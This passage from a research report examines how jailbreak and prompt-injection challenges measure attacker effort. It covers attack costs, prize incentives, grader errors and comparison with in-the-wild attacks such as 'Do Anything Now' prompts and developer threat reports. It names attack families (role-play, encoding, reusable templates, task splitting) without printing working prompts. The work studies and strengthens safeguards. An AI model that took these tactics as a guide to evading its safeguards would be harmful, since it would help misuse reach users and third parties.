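The entries marked "over $14,200" are lower bounds on an attacker's average cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that the true share that would work is below about three in 1,000. An attacker would then have to test at least 333 combinations on average, which would cost $14,200. Timm and colleagues say that an attacker "will have to spend" at least this much, but the calculation limits only the average. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, one attacker in four would find one within the first 100.

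The same $14,200 appears for every unbroken model and domain, so the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. It also doesn't mean that either model is unbreakable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The prices cover only API charges, not labour or the risk of losing an account, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attack would therefore cost a beginner more than the table suggests. A skilled attacker, however, should spend less on the search than the table suggests. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random search. Such a person might therefore need only one or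 two tries.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they expect to be most useful against the strongest models. Their automated grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so some of the weaker models' failures probably went uncounted. They also varied their assumptions one at a time to see how much each mattered. Grok's median cost across domains was $925 for an attacker who skipped the cheap first test and $164 for one who used it. But the ranking of the models stayed the same throughout, so it is better supported than any of the prices.

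### Hours of expert work

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's specialists had jailbroken every model they tried, and gives the time they took to find universal jailbreaks. They took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. On a single model, they needed about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models at the time, December 2025, the search took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider.

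Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the model that took 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, so that figure leaves out the time someone else spent discovering the attack. If the team spent the seven hours finding a new attack, part of the 40-fold increase comes from comparing the reuse of a known attack with the discovery of a new one. The specialists also improve as they work, so later models face better attackers, which would make the increase understate the improvement in safeguards. Each figure is also a single result from one team, and the spread among teams in LLMail-Inject suggests that another team could have taken far more or less time.

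Hours are harder to measure in a public challenge because volunteers work in their own time and may practise elsewhere. The organiser can log the time each person spends on the page and ask them to estimate the rest. Attempts are easier to count, but ten careful ones may take longer than 1,000 scripted ones, so recording both hours and attempts is useful.

### What participants learn from a failed attempt

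Feedback makes each attempt more useful to the attacker. Its effect on the result depends on what a real attacker would learn.

Someone attacking a chatbot can read the refusal, so a challenge that hides the replies makes the system look safer than it is. Someone who sends a malicious email to another person's AI assistant usually can't see what the assistant does with it. LLMail-Inject also hid the assistant's output, but it showed participants whether their email had reached the assistant, got past the defences and triggered the right action, which helped them find the part of an attack to fix. In the first phase, the assistant tried to send a message in about 19% of cases where a defence had detected the attack, but in only 4% of cases where none had. A participant who could see both results could work on making an attack persuasive without making it easy to detect, while a real attacker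 would mostly see that nothing had happened.

Instant grading of harmful answers also gives participants an advantage, but how much it helps depends on the harm. It makes little difference to someone who wants a scam letter, which they can judge by reading, or an exploit, which they can often test. It could matter far more for weapon instructions, as in Anthropic's demo.

An organiser can measure the effect of feedback by randomly assigning participants to get grades either after every attempt or only at the end. If the first group achieves 30% of the goals and the second 10%, feedback accounts for much of the first group's success. Participants who must wait for grades may lose interest and leave, so the organiser should compare how many attempts each group made before comparing their success rates.

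### Bans, investigations and patches

In most challenges, the provider suspends some or all of its usual powers to ban accounts, investigate their owners and change the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, left its classifiers unchanged during its demo.

A ban matters because it limits the number of attempts. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, someone who loses the account after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 63%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, so a time penalty for each ban, as Clymer and colleagues propose, is more realistic than ignoring bans or removing the participant for good. An investigation can limit attempts further by linking the ten accounts and closing them together.

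Patching is harder to imitate. Challenge participants submit their successful attacks, and the organiser's staff may watch the logs closely for a few weeks. Real attackers hide what works, so the provider has to find it among ordinary traffic. A challenge with patching can therefore make the provider look faster at fixing attacks than it would be in practice.

| Rule of the challenge | What differs in real use | Probable effect on measured risk |
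|---|---|---|
| A low limit on attempts | A persistent attacker can continue | Understates it |
| Hidden replies in a chat challenge | The attacker can read refusals | Understates it |
| An instant grade for each answer | The attacker has to judge or test the answer | Overstates it, most for harms that are hard to test |
| A notice of which defence stopped the attack | The attacker often sees only that it failed | Overstates it |
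| No bans or investigations | The provider can interrupt a campaign | Overstates it |
| Permanent removal after one ban | The attacker can open another account | Understates it |
| Unchanged safeguards | The provider can patch a known attack | Overstates it, most for long campaigns |
| Patches based on participants' own reports | The provider has to discover the attack | Understates it |

The table gives only the direction of each effect, and the effects can add up or cancel out. A challenge with instant grading and a limit of five attempts could therefore be too harsh or too lenient.

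### A frozen phase, then a responsive one

If the provider changes the safeguards halfway through a challenge, the overall success rate mixes results from two different systems. The organiser can avoid this by dividing the event into two phases. During the frozen phase, the model and its defences stay the same, so the organiser can plot effort curves and compare systems. During the responsive phase, the provider may ban users, investigate attacks and patch the safeguards.

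LLMail-Inject came close to this design. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. About 3,000 of them, or less than 1%, succeeded from end to end. The organisers then strengthened the defences by updating the text classifier, revising the judge's instructions, removing special characters from the input and blocking close copies of earlier attacks. They reopened the challenge for five weeks in March and April and received another 90,916 submissions. In this second phase, nobody beat the assistant based on GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. The defences did not change during either phase, so the experiment tested one round of patching rather than a provider's day-to-day responses.

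It is hard to tell which change helped, because Abdelnabi and colleagues made them all at once. They also dropped the two levels in which the assistant searched for relevant emails, and new teams joined. The second phase's attacks were harder for some defences to catch, but not for all. Among attacks that got the assistant to try to send a message, the original text classifier caught 60% in the first phase but only 43% in the second. The judge's rate fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 96.5%, and one detector that monitors a model's internal activity did better on the newer attacks.

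Replaying old attacks is an easy way to check a patch, but it makes the new defence look stronger than it is, because a blocklist built from the first phase's attacks will stop those attacks by design. The provider needs to know how long people take to find a way around the patch. To separate the effect of the patch from the effect of more skilled attackers, the organiser can keep the original system running during the second phase and randomly assign participants to the original or the patched version.

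A frozen phase is enough for many challenges, including those meant to prove that a jailbreak exists, compare two models or estimate how much effort it takes to break a fixed safeguard. A provider that claims it can contain attacks on its live service also has to test its response. This responsive phase should come after the frozen one, when the provider has a baseline and a set of known weaknesses.

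For each successful attack in the responsive phase, the organiser should record how long the provider took to notice it, how long the patch took, and how many harmful answers got through in the meantime. The provider should have to find attacks in its own logs before it sees participants' reports. After each patch, the challenge should stay open for at least as long as participants needed to find the original attack, because a small change of wording may make the attack work again.

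## Recruiting, paying and scoring the attackers

Two challenges with identical rules can collect very different attacks if different people enter them or if their prizes reward different things. The grader decides which attacks count as successes, and its mistakes can favour some attack families over others.

### Who volunteers

Contest entrants range from beginners to specialists, and a small group solves most of the difficult tasks. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 504 people registered for the HackerOne and Hack The Box event of September 2025, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, and 72 solved them all. Of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last one, which required a chain of steps. Of the other 93 solvers, 46 tried it and one succeeded.

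Bozdemir and colleagues also report that about 98% of active players solved the easiest task, but they counted players as active only if they had solved something, so the figure leaves out everyone who tried and solved nothing. Among all registrants, 42% solved that task. The success rate among people who tried it is between the two figures.

People who misuse models probably vary in skill just as widely, but they have different motives. A fraudster who wants a scam letter stops after getting a usable one, and can switch to another model if the first keeps refusing. A contest entrant has to break the model the organiser chose and often has reasons to continue after the first success. In the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan offered the top ten participants fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute, as well as prize money.

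Entrants also have permission to attack, so they have less reason to disguise a request or give up early than someone who could lose an account or be investigated.

Subject knowledge matters most when the challenge concerns weapons. A skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology may not notice that an answer is wrong, while someone planning an attack has a reason to learn it. A group can also combine jailbreaking skill with subject knowledge. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed the top five of 18,201 teams in a 2019 computer security competition and found that the teams divided the work by speciality, although some members had never met. An organiser who admits applicants one by one may miss what such a group could do.

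### Gray Swan's shrinking pool

Gray Swan relaunched its Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking models had been much easier when the Arena opened in September 2024. At that time, entrants broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes, and clever entrants could usually break models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Most targets today are agents, and setting up an attack on one takes more technical skill. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

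This is one executive's account, and his company sells access to skilled attackers and so benefits if they are scarce. The Arena's Discord community still has about 15,000 members, although Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people engaged. That figure doesn't show how many members can attack an agent, so he may be right that skilled attackers are scarce.

A drop in successful attacks could mean that models have become safer or that fewer good attackers turned up. An organiser can help tell which by including the same old model in each new contest. If new entrants break it about as quickly as earlier entrants did, the attackers have probably not become weaker. The organiser should keep the earlier winning attacks on that model private so that newcomers can't copy them.

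Gray Swan is trying to enlarge the pool of attackers with beginner challenges, training certificates and a route into professional testing work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. But people who learn from the same exercises may attack in similar ways, so a larger pool may not produce more varied attacks. Regular entrants also get a lot of practice. According to Reflection, Gray Swan's injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. A model that does worse in the sixth round than a similar model did in the first may have faced better attackers.

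### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI selects its attackers much more tightly. In July, it made the GPT-5.5 programme a standing private one and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though GPT-5.5 left the programme after 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the April 2026 terms covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

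Vetting reduces the risk of paying someone who wants the dangerous answers, and secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from spreading. But these conditions deter researchers who want to publish, people who want to stay anonymous, and anyone who plans to use or sell a jailbreak. The last group is closest to the attackers OpenAI worries about. A larger reward may attract some people who would otherwise sell, but it gives a committed attacker little reason to apply.

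Changes to the prizes also make results from different years hard to compare. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get all ten questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The April 2026 terms kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. They also dropped the $10,000 prize, so a team with several narrower jailbreaks could receive only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

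Fewer questions make a universal jailbreak easier to achieve. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, and the questions are independent. It would get every question answered 11% of the time in a set of ten and 33% of the time in a set of five. The number of universal jailbreaks could therefore triple even if the safeguards were no weaker. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect could be larger or smaller. An organiser can avoid the problem by recording how many questions each attack got answered, even if only a complete set wins the main prize.

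### How prizes shape the attacks

Participants put their effort where the money is, and each kind of prize favours different attacks.

| What the prize rewards | Attacks it encourages | Attacks it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing first | Familiar attacks that work at once | Slow methods, and new routes to a goal someone has already reached |
| The most breaks | Templates that work on many models and requests | Attacks tailored to one target |
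| The shortest prompt | Brief attacks, and many trimmed versions of one idea | Long role-plays and gradual escalation |
| Novelty | Unusual attacks | Old tricks that still work |
| Universal success | General methods | Attacks that suit only one kind of request |

Gray Swan combined several of these in the $171,800 prize fund for its 2025 agent challenge. It set aside $86,000 for the people with the most breaks, counting one break per person for each behaviour on each model and settling ties by speed. Another $45,000 went into pools that paid the same amount for every break. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks sharing $15,000 would earn $5 each. A further $25,800 was for the first person to break all of a week's new behaviours on a given model.

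Participants earned as much under these rules for reusing an attack as for inventing one. A participant with a template that worked on one model could try it on the others within minutes, while a new kind of attack might take days and earn nothing on a behaviour the participant had already broken. Zou and colleagues describe one template from the challenge that needed only a new request inserted. With a single message, it worked on 45% to 58% of the behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models. Real attackers reuse templates too, but the number of copies in the contest's data partly reflects what Gray Swan paid for them.

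### A competition for the shortest attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The study included a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents in a simulated workplace by writing text that an agent would read while doing a task for someone else, so the attacks were indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

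A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the seven top scorers won between $250 and $8,000. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200, which other participants could take by finding a shorter one. Nasr and colleagues wanted the length penalty to keep people improving their attacks, which would produce more and better data.

The $200 prizes probably encouraged people to shorten their attacks more than the points did. Cutting an attack from 400 tokens to 100 would raise its score from 4,600 to 4,900, while solving another challenge could add well over 4,000 points. The overall ranking therefore depended mostly on how many challenges a person solved. The $200 prizes depended entirely on length, so anyone who wanted one had a reason to keep trimming an attack that already worked. As a result, the competition's data probably include many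 trimmed versions of the same attack. Someone who hides instructions in a real email has little reason to save twenty words, so the competition is a poor guide to how long real attacks are.

Participants beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues also ran an automated search on 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares a crowd with a single run of a program, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, and they expect the search would do better with several runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition is good evidence that these defences fail against a motivated crowd, but weaker evidence that a skilled person outperforms a program.

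The competition's success rates are also an unreliable guide to how much each defence helped. Nasr and colleagues ran the same task with and without a defence, and didn't tell participants that some versions had one. In 17 of their 30 comparisons, which covered five defences, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it.

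A detector that screens out suspicious text should not make a model easier to fool. More likely, participants worked out an attack on the undefended version and reused it on the defended one, or different people attempted the two versions. Randomly assigning each participant to one version would have prevented the first problem and greatly reduced the second.

### Copying and prolific participants

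A contest's data can contain many copies of one attack even when participants don't share their work. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their injection contest, but an attack that differed by a single character still counted as new. They found one group of 63 near-copies from a single participant and four smaller groups. Three of the smaller groups also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fourth. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques.

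A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Some participants may also have used the same strategy repeatedly, and Dziemian and colleagues left any such repetition in the data because they saw no clearly correct way to remove it. A strategy's success rate may therefore partly reflect the skill of the people who preferred it. If the best participant prefers role-play, for example, role-play will look more effective than it would if less skilled people had used it.

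Gray Swan told participants in the 2025 challenge to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended. This rule makes the entries more independent and stops people from winning money with someone else's work. It also makes the contest less like real misuse, because once somebody posts a jailbreak online, thousands of people can use it. A contest without sharing may therefore underrepresent attacks that would spread widely outside it.

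Paying only the first person to report an attack creates a different kind of duplication. Cuevas and colleagues cite research on software bounties in which 30–40% of submissions were duplicates, because hunters often worked on the same bug without knowing it. Organisers should at least count the later reports, even if they then discard them. An attack that 20 people find independently is probably easy to find, which matters for any claim about the effort an attacker needs.

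### Choosing requests and recognising success

Attackers can win easily if the list of forbidden requests includes some that the system would answer without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study, where the tested models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Before a contest, an organiser should have experts check whether each request is harmful, then send it to the defended system several times without a jailbreak. If the system answers a harmless request, the organiser can drop it from the list. If it answers a dangerous one, the safeguards have failed without an attack, and the organiser should report that separately.

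Participants sometimes grade their own attacks first. In the injection contest, they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Unsubmitted attempts counted as failures even if they had worked. This is a small problem when participants can easily see that an agent has deleted a file, but a more serious one when recognising a harmful answer takes knowledge of chemistry that most of them lack.

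The official grader also makes two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes by mistake. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate the grader will report on average:

*observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)*

They illustrate it with two systems, each of which gives a harmful answer to half of the attacks. The grader is 80% accurate on both but makes different mistakes. The figures they report imply that on one system it passes 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, so the observed rate is

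*0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60*

On the other system it passes 76% of successes and 16% of failures, which gives 0.46. The systems are equally safe, but one appears 14 percentage points worse.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are in many contests. Suppose 1% of attempts really succeed, and the grader passes 90% of successes and 2% of failures. The observed rate is then about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are mistakes. An organiser who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards:

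*true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)*

This recovers the 1%, but only if the error rates are accurate. If the organiser assumed a false positive rate of 2.5% when it was actually 2%, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%.

Appeals correct only some of these errors. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge and Nasr and colleagues' competition both let participants ask a person to review a decision. Participants have good reason to appeal when the grader rejects a successful attack, but no reason to when it accepts a failed one, so appeals raise the true positive rate without removing false positives. They may also favour experienced entrants, who know when a decision is worth challenging.

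### When the grader misreads an attack family

A grader's error rates can differ between attack families, which distorts the recorded mix of successful attacks as well as the overall success rate. For example, an attacker who encodes a request may also ask the model to encode its answer, making the answer harder to grade. Suppose a contest produces 100 real successes with role-play and 100 with encoding. The grader recognises 90 of the role-play successes but only 30 of the encoded ones, because it can't read the rest. Encoding then makes up 25% of the recorded successes instead of 50%, and an organiser might conclude that the safeguards handle it well.

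Instant feedback makes the distortion worse, because participants who see their encoded attacks fail will try something else. Encoding then becomes rarer among all attempts, not only the successful ones.

Graders can also overcount harmful replies. A simple grader that checks only for refusals may count any unreadable reply as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem with attacks that add strings of nonsense characters, which may cause a model to make things up. Some graders count the invented content as a harmful answer, so these attacks can look more successful than they are.

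The HackerOne and Hack The Box event largely avoided this problem because players proved success by submitting a captured "flag", which a program can check exactly. Bozdemir and colleagues found that encoding and other format tricks worked reliably there. A contest that used a language model to read the answers might have counted far fewer of the same attacks as successes.

### Remedies

A participant survey helps the organiser see how the crowd differs from the attackers the claim is about. It should ask about hours spent, tools used, experience with jailbreaking and knowledge of the harmful subject. For each successful attack, participants should say whether they invented, adapted or copied it. The organiser also needs answers from people who never succeeded, and could pay everyone a small amount for completing the survey. Some answers will be unreliable, since people may hide that they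 copied an attack, but rough answers are better than guessing from usernames.

Separate prize tracks stop one incentive from shaping all the data. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge included $5,000 for newcomers' first breaks and $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. To win the refusal prize, participants had to submit examples that were meaningfully different from one another. An organiser could apply the same condition to successful attacks and add a prize for old public jailbreaks that still work, since novelty prizes discourage people from submitting them. The organiser should record which prize each attack was submitted for and report the tracks separately, because the mix of attacks in a combined total would depend on the size of the prizes.

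Capping the number of successful attacks counted per person limits the influence of prolific participants. Suppose 99 people each submit two successful role-play attacks and one person submits 300 successful encoding attacks. Encoding makes up 60% of the successes, but only 2.5% if the organiser counts at most five per person. The capped figure is closer to the 1% of people who used encoding. It is less suitable for estimating the volume of attacks on a product, because one real attacker with a script may also send hundreds. It is therefore better to keep every attack, apply the cap during the analysis, and publish both figures.

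Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the grader separately for each system and each jailbreak method. People who know the subject should regrade a random sample from each attack family, with any encoded answers decoded first. The sample has to include attacks the grader rejected as well as those it passed, and it has to be large. If reviewers check 100 rejected encoding attacks and find no missed successes, the true share of misses could still be as high as 3%. In a contest with 10,000 rejected encoding attacks, that would be up to 300 missed successes, enough to change the family's ranking if the grader had recorded only 50 successes.

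## Gathering a reference sample of attacks seen in the wild

To judge whether a challenge's attacks resemble real misuse, an organiser must compare them with a reference sample of in-the-wild attacks, which are attacks made on deployed systems outside any test. Like the challenge's own attacks, this sample can't be random, because no list of in-the-wild attacks exists to draw from, and attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet.

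The organiser has to rely on records that other people made for other purposes. Researchers have published chat logs and collected jailbreak prompts from online forums. Developers hold records of the traffic their safeguards flag and publish accounts of some cases. Each source misses different attacks, so the attacks in a challenge could closely match those in one source but differ greatly from those in another.

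### Public chat logs

Two collections of about a million conversations each are open to researchers. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) comes from a free service that let people chat with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from April 2023 to May 2024. Users needed no account, but they had to agree that the researchers could collect and share their chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was gathered between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could try 25 models and compare them. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use.

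Both logs include the models' replies, so a researcher can see what people asked for, how they asked and whether it worked. But they cover only people who chose these sites. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that intends to publish the conversation, while the lack of registration may attract people who want to test a model's limits. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) claims that anonymity typically makes jailbreak attempts more common on public platforms than on commercial ones. This is plausible, but checking it would require the commercial providers' logs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Researchers can't tell from a log whether someone wanted the answer or was only testing whether the model would give it.

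The choice of models also affects which attacks appear. Almost half the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model without safety training that the site offered by default, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. People rarely need a sophisticated jailbreak for a model that seldom refuses, so the log probably contains few of the attacks people would use against a well-defended model.

Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they use software to pick out the suspicious ones. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of the user's messages. The tool detects content such as sex, hatred and violence, not attack mechanisms, so it can flag a crude request that involves no jailbreak and miss a disguised dangerous request. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that the tool flagged were sexual, so the log is a reasonable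 reference for attempts to get erotica but a poor one for attempts to get help with fraud or weapons.

Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat are exact copies of prompts that were circulating online, and a few people used some of them heavily. The most frequent prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now", a well-known role-play prompt, was used 2,337 times by 531 users. The organiser should therefore count both uses and users, as with prolific participants in a contest.

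Both logs are also old. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses towards the end. It uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of what it describes as non-conversational activity. An organiser who needs recent attacks therefore can't just take the latest months.

### Mining the logs for tactics

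*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used single-message conversations from both collections in which OpenAI's tool had flagged either the message or the reply. The researchers sent each message to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful answer. After reading about 200 of these messages, they defined 35 tactics and had GPT-4 search the whole set for those tactics and any new ones.

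A tactic here is a single device, such as putting a disclaimer before harmful content, so one prompt can contain several. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics in ordinary users' prompts, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. They applied the same procedure to prompts from three automated attack methods and found between 118 and 162 clusters for each. They concluded that the ordinary users' prompts contained the richest set of tactics.

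The cluster counts exaggerate the difference, because larger samples nearly always contain more clusters, and the logs supplied about 16,850 prompts while each automated method supplied only about 400. The logs had fewer clusters per prompt than one of the automated methods (0.34 against 0.41), but that ratio understates the variety in the logs, since repeats become more common as a sample grows. Comparing 400 random prompts from each source would have settled the question. The average number of tactics per prompt is better evidence. It was 6.3 in the logs and between 3.9 and 4.7 for the automated methods, which suggests that users' prompts were more elaborate, though the filters had already removed those that failed against a weak model.

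The researchers then combined the mined tactics into new attacks and compared them with PAIR, an automated method that revises a prompt after each failure. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming found a working attack for 79.9% of requests and PAIR for 78.6%. WildTeaming did better when the researchers asked for several distinct attacks on each request. Its average success rate for finding one to five of them within 30 tries was 60.1%, against 44.9% for PAIR. In its best comparison with earlier methods, it found 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks. The target models are now mainly of historical interest, but the result shows that methods with similar success rates at finding one attack can differ greatly in how many distinct attacks they find.

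The clusters can also serve as a checklist for coverage, though an incomplete one. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, for a combined total of 5,688, so only about 740 appeared in both. Either log alone would have missed many tactics found in the other. Some clusters may also be the same idea in different words, so 5,688 is not a reliable count of distinct tactics, and it is even less reliable as a count of attack families.

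### Prompts shared in online communities

Some attackers publish their methods. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from users' tags, and shared their data.

A collection of posts can't show how often people use each prompt, because a post counts once whether nobody copies it or thousands do. Almost 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most were amateurs. On JailbreakChat, one of the websites in their study, logged-in users could vote prompts up or down, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the net votes as a signal of how well each prompt had worked over time. But the site sorted prompts by votes, so early favourites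 probably drew more attention and more votes.

Attackers also keep some prompts off public sites. Shen and colleagues joined six Discord servers and found members asking others not to share prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One group of related prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. An organiser who searches only public pages would find such attacks months late and miss any that stayed on private servers.

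Many shared prompts are templates to which the user adds a request, so they show the attack family but not the user's goal. To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 390 forbidden questions, 30 for each of 13 topics. These questions were a sensible way to compare prompts, but they don't show how many people want a scam letter and how many want help with a weapon.

### Traffic that developers flag

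A developer can see attacks by people who never share a prompt or visit a research site. Outsiders mostly have to rely on summaries because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, commercial vendors often withhold their logs for competitive reasons.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) summarises the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so a challenge that offered only a chat box would differ greatly from this sample. However, Guru and colleagues included only those banned accounts that had enough detail about what the users did. People who made heavy use of an agent may have left more detail than those who asked a few questions in a chat, in which case the true share using Claude Code would be lower.

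The study classifies the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that intruders use against computer systems. It found that 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities for attacks, while 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. These figures can help an organiser choose realistic requests for a hacking challenge. They don't show how many people used role-play, encoding or other methods to get past the safeguards, because the catalogue covers attacks on computers, not ways around a model's refusals.

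Changes in detection can also look like changes in misuse. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### What threat reports document

Developers also publish detailed accounts of individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) suggested that the cases in an earlier report probably reflected consistent patterns. Even if those patterns are widespread, cases chosen for their novelty can't show how common each pattern is. Contests that pay for novelty have a similar bias, so a close match between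 a contest and a threat report may only mean that both favour unusual attacks.

The reports document behaviour that most challenges leave out. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it if they had. In another, criminals stole a company's access keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban in that case would apply to an account the attackers don't own. Anthropic (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal personal data and extort the data's owners.

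OpenAI has documented offenders who use several models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes cases of romance scams and covert influence operations. Unlike contest entrants, these offenders aren't tied to one model, so a real campaign might include only a few attempts against each.

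One of the extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate software bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. If the claim is true, bounty participants and criminals overlap more than an organiser might assume.

These observations are distinct from the developers' interpretations of them. Anthropic can see in its logs that someone used Claude to build malware. Its 2025 claim that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime is an interpretation, because it depends on what the same people could have done without AI. Its 2026 claim that campaigns by lone operators would have required many skilled people a year earlier is also an interpretation. Both claims may well be right, but a handful of cases without a comparison group can't show how large the effect is.

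The case studies can also leave out how attackers got the model to help, which matters most to a challenge organiser. Anthropic's account of the espionage case describes the malware and its targets at length but doesn't explain this. The operators might have falsely claimed permission to test the systems, split the work into harmless-looking parts, or met no refusal at all. Each possibility would call for a different kind of challenge. Without such details, outsiders can't assign the case to an attack family.

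| Source | Attack family | Attacker's goal | How common each family is | Whether the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | Yes | Yes | Only among that site's visitors | Yes, from the reply |
| Community posts | Yes | Seldom | No | Only from comments and votes |
| A developer's own traffic | Yes | Usually | Yes, after correcting for missed attacks | Usually |
| Threat reports | Sometimes | Yes | No | Often |

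### Attacks that detectors miss

A developer's own traffic is usually the best source for a claim about its product, but the developer's records include only the attacks it has detected. Suppose attackers make 1,000 role-play attacks and 1,000 attacks that split a task over several accounts. If the developer detects 80% of the role-play attacks and 20% of the splitting attacks, it records 800 role-play attacks and 200 splitting attacks. Role-play then appears four times as common as splitting, although the two are equally common.

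Suppose role-play and a second family of attacks are equally common in the wild, but role-play makes up 80% of the recorded attacks because the developer catches it more often. A challenge that collected equal numbers of both would have the right mix, but would look badly unrepresentative compared with this record. A challenge whose attacks were 80% role-play would appear to match perfectly. The developer might then put most of its effort into role-play, even though it already catches those attacks.

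In general, if *w_f* is the true share of attacks in family *f* and *d_f* is the share of them that the developer detects, then

*recorded share of f = (w_f × d_f) ÷ Σ (w_g × d_g)*

where the sum runs over all families *g*. If the developer knows the detection rates, it can reverse the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Here, 800 ÷ 0.8 and 200 ÷ 0.2 both give 1,000. The method can't recover a family that the monitoring never catches, because there is no count to divide.

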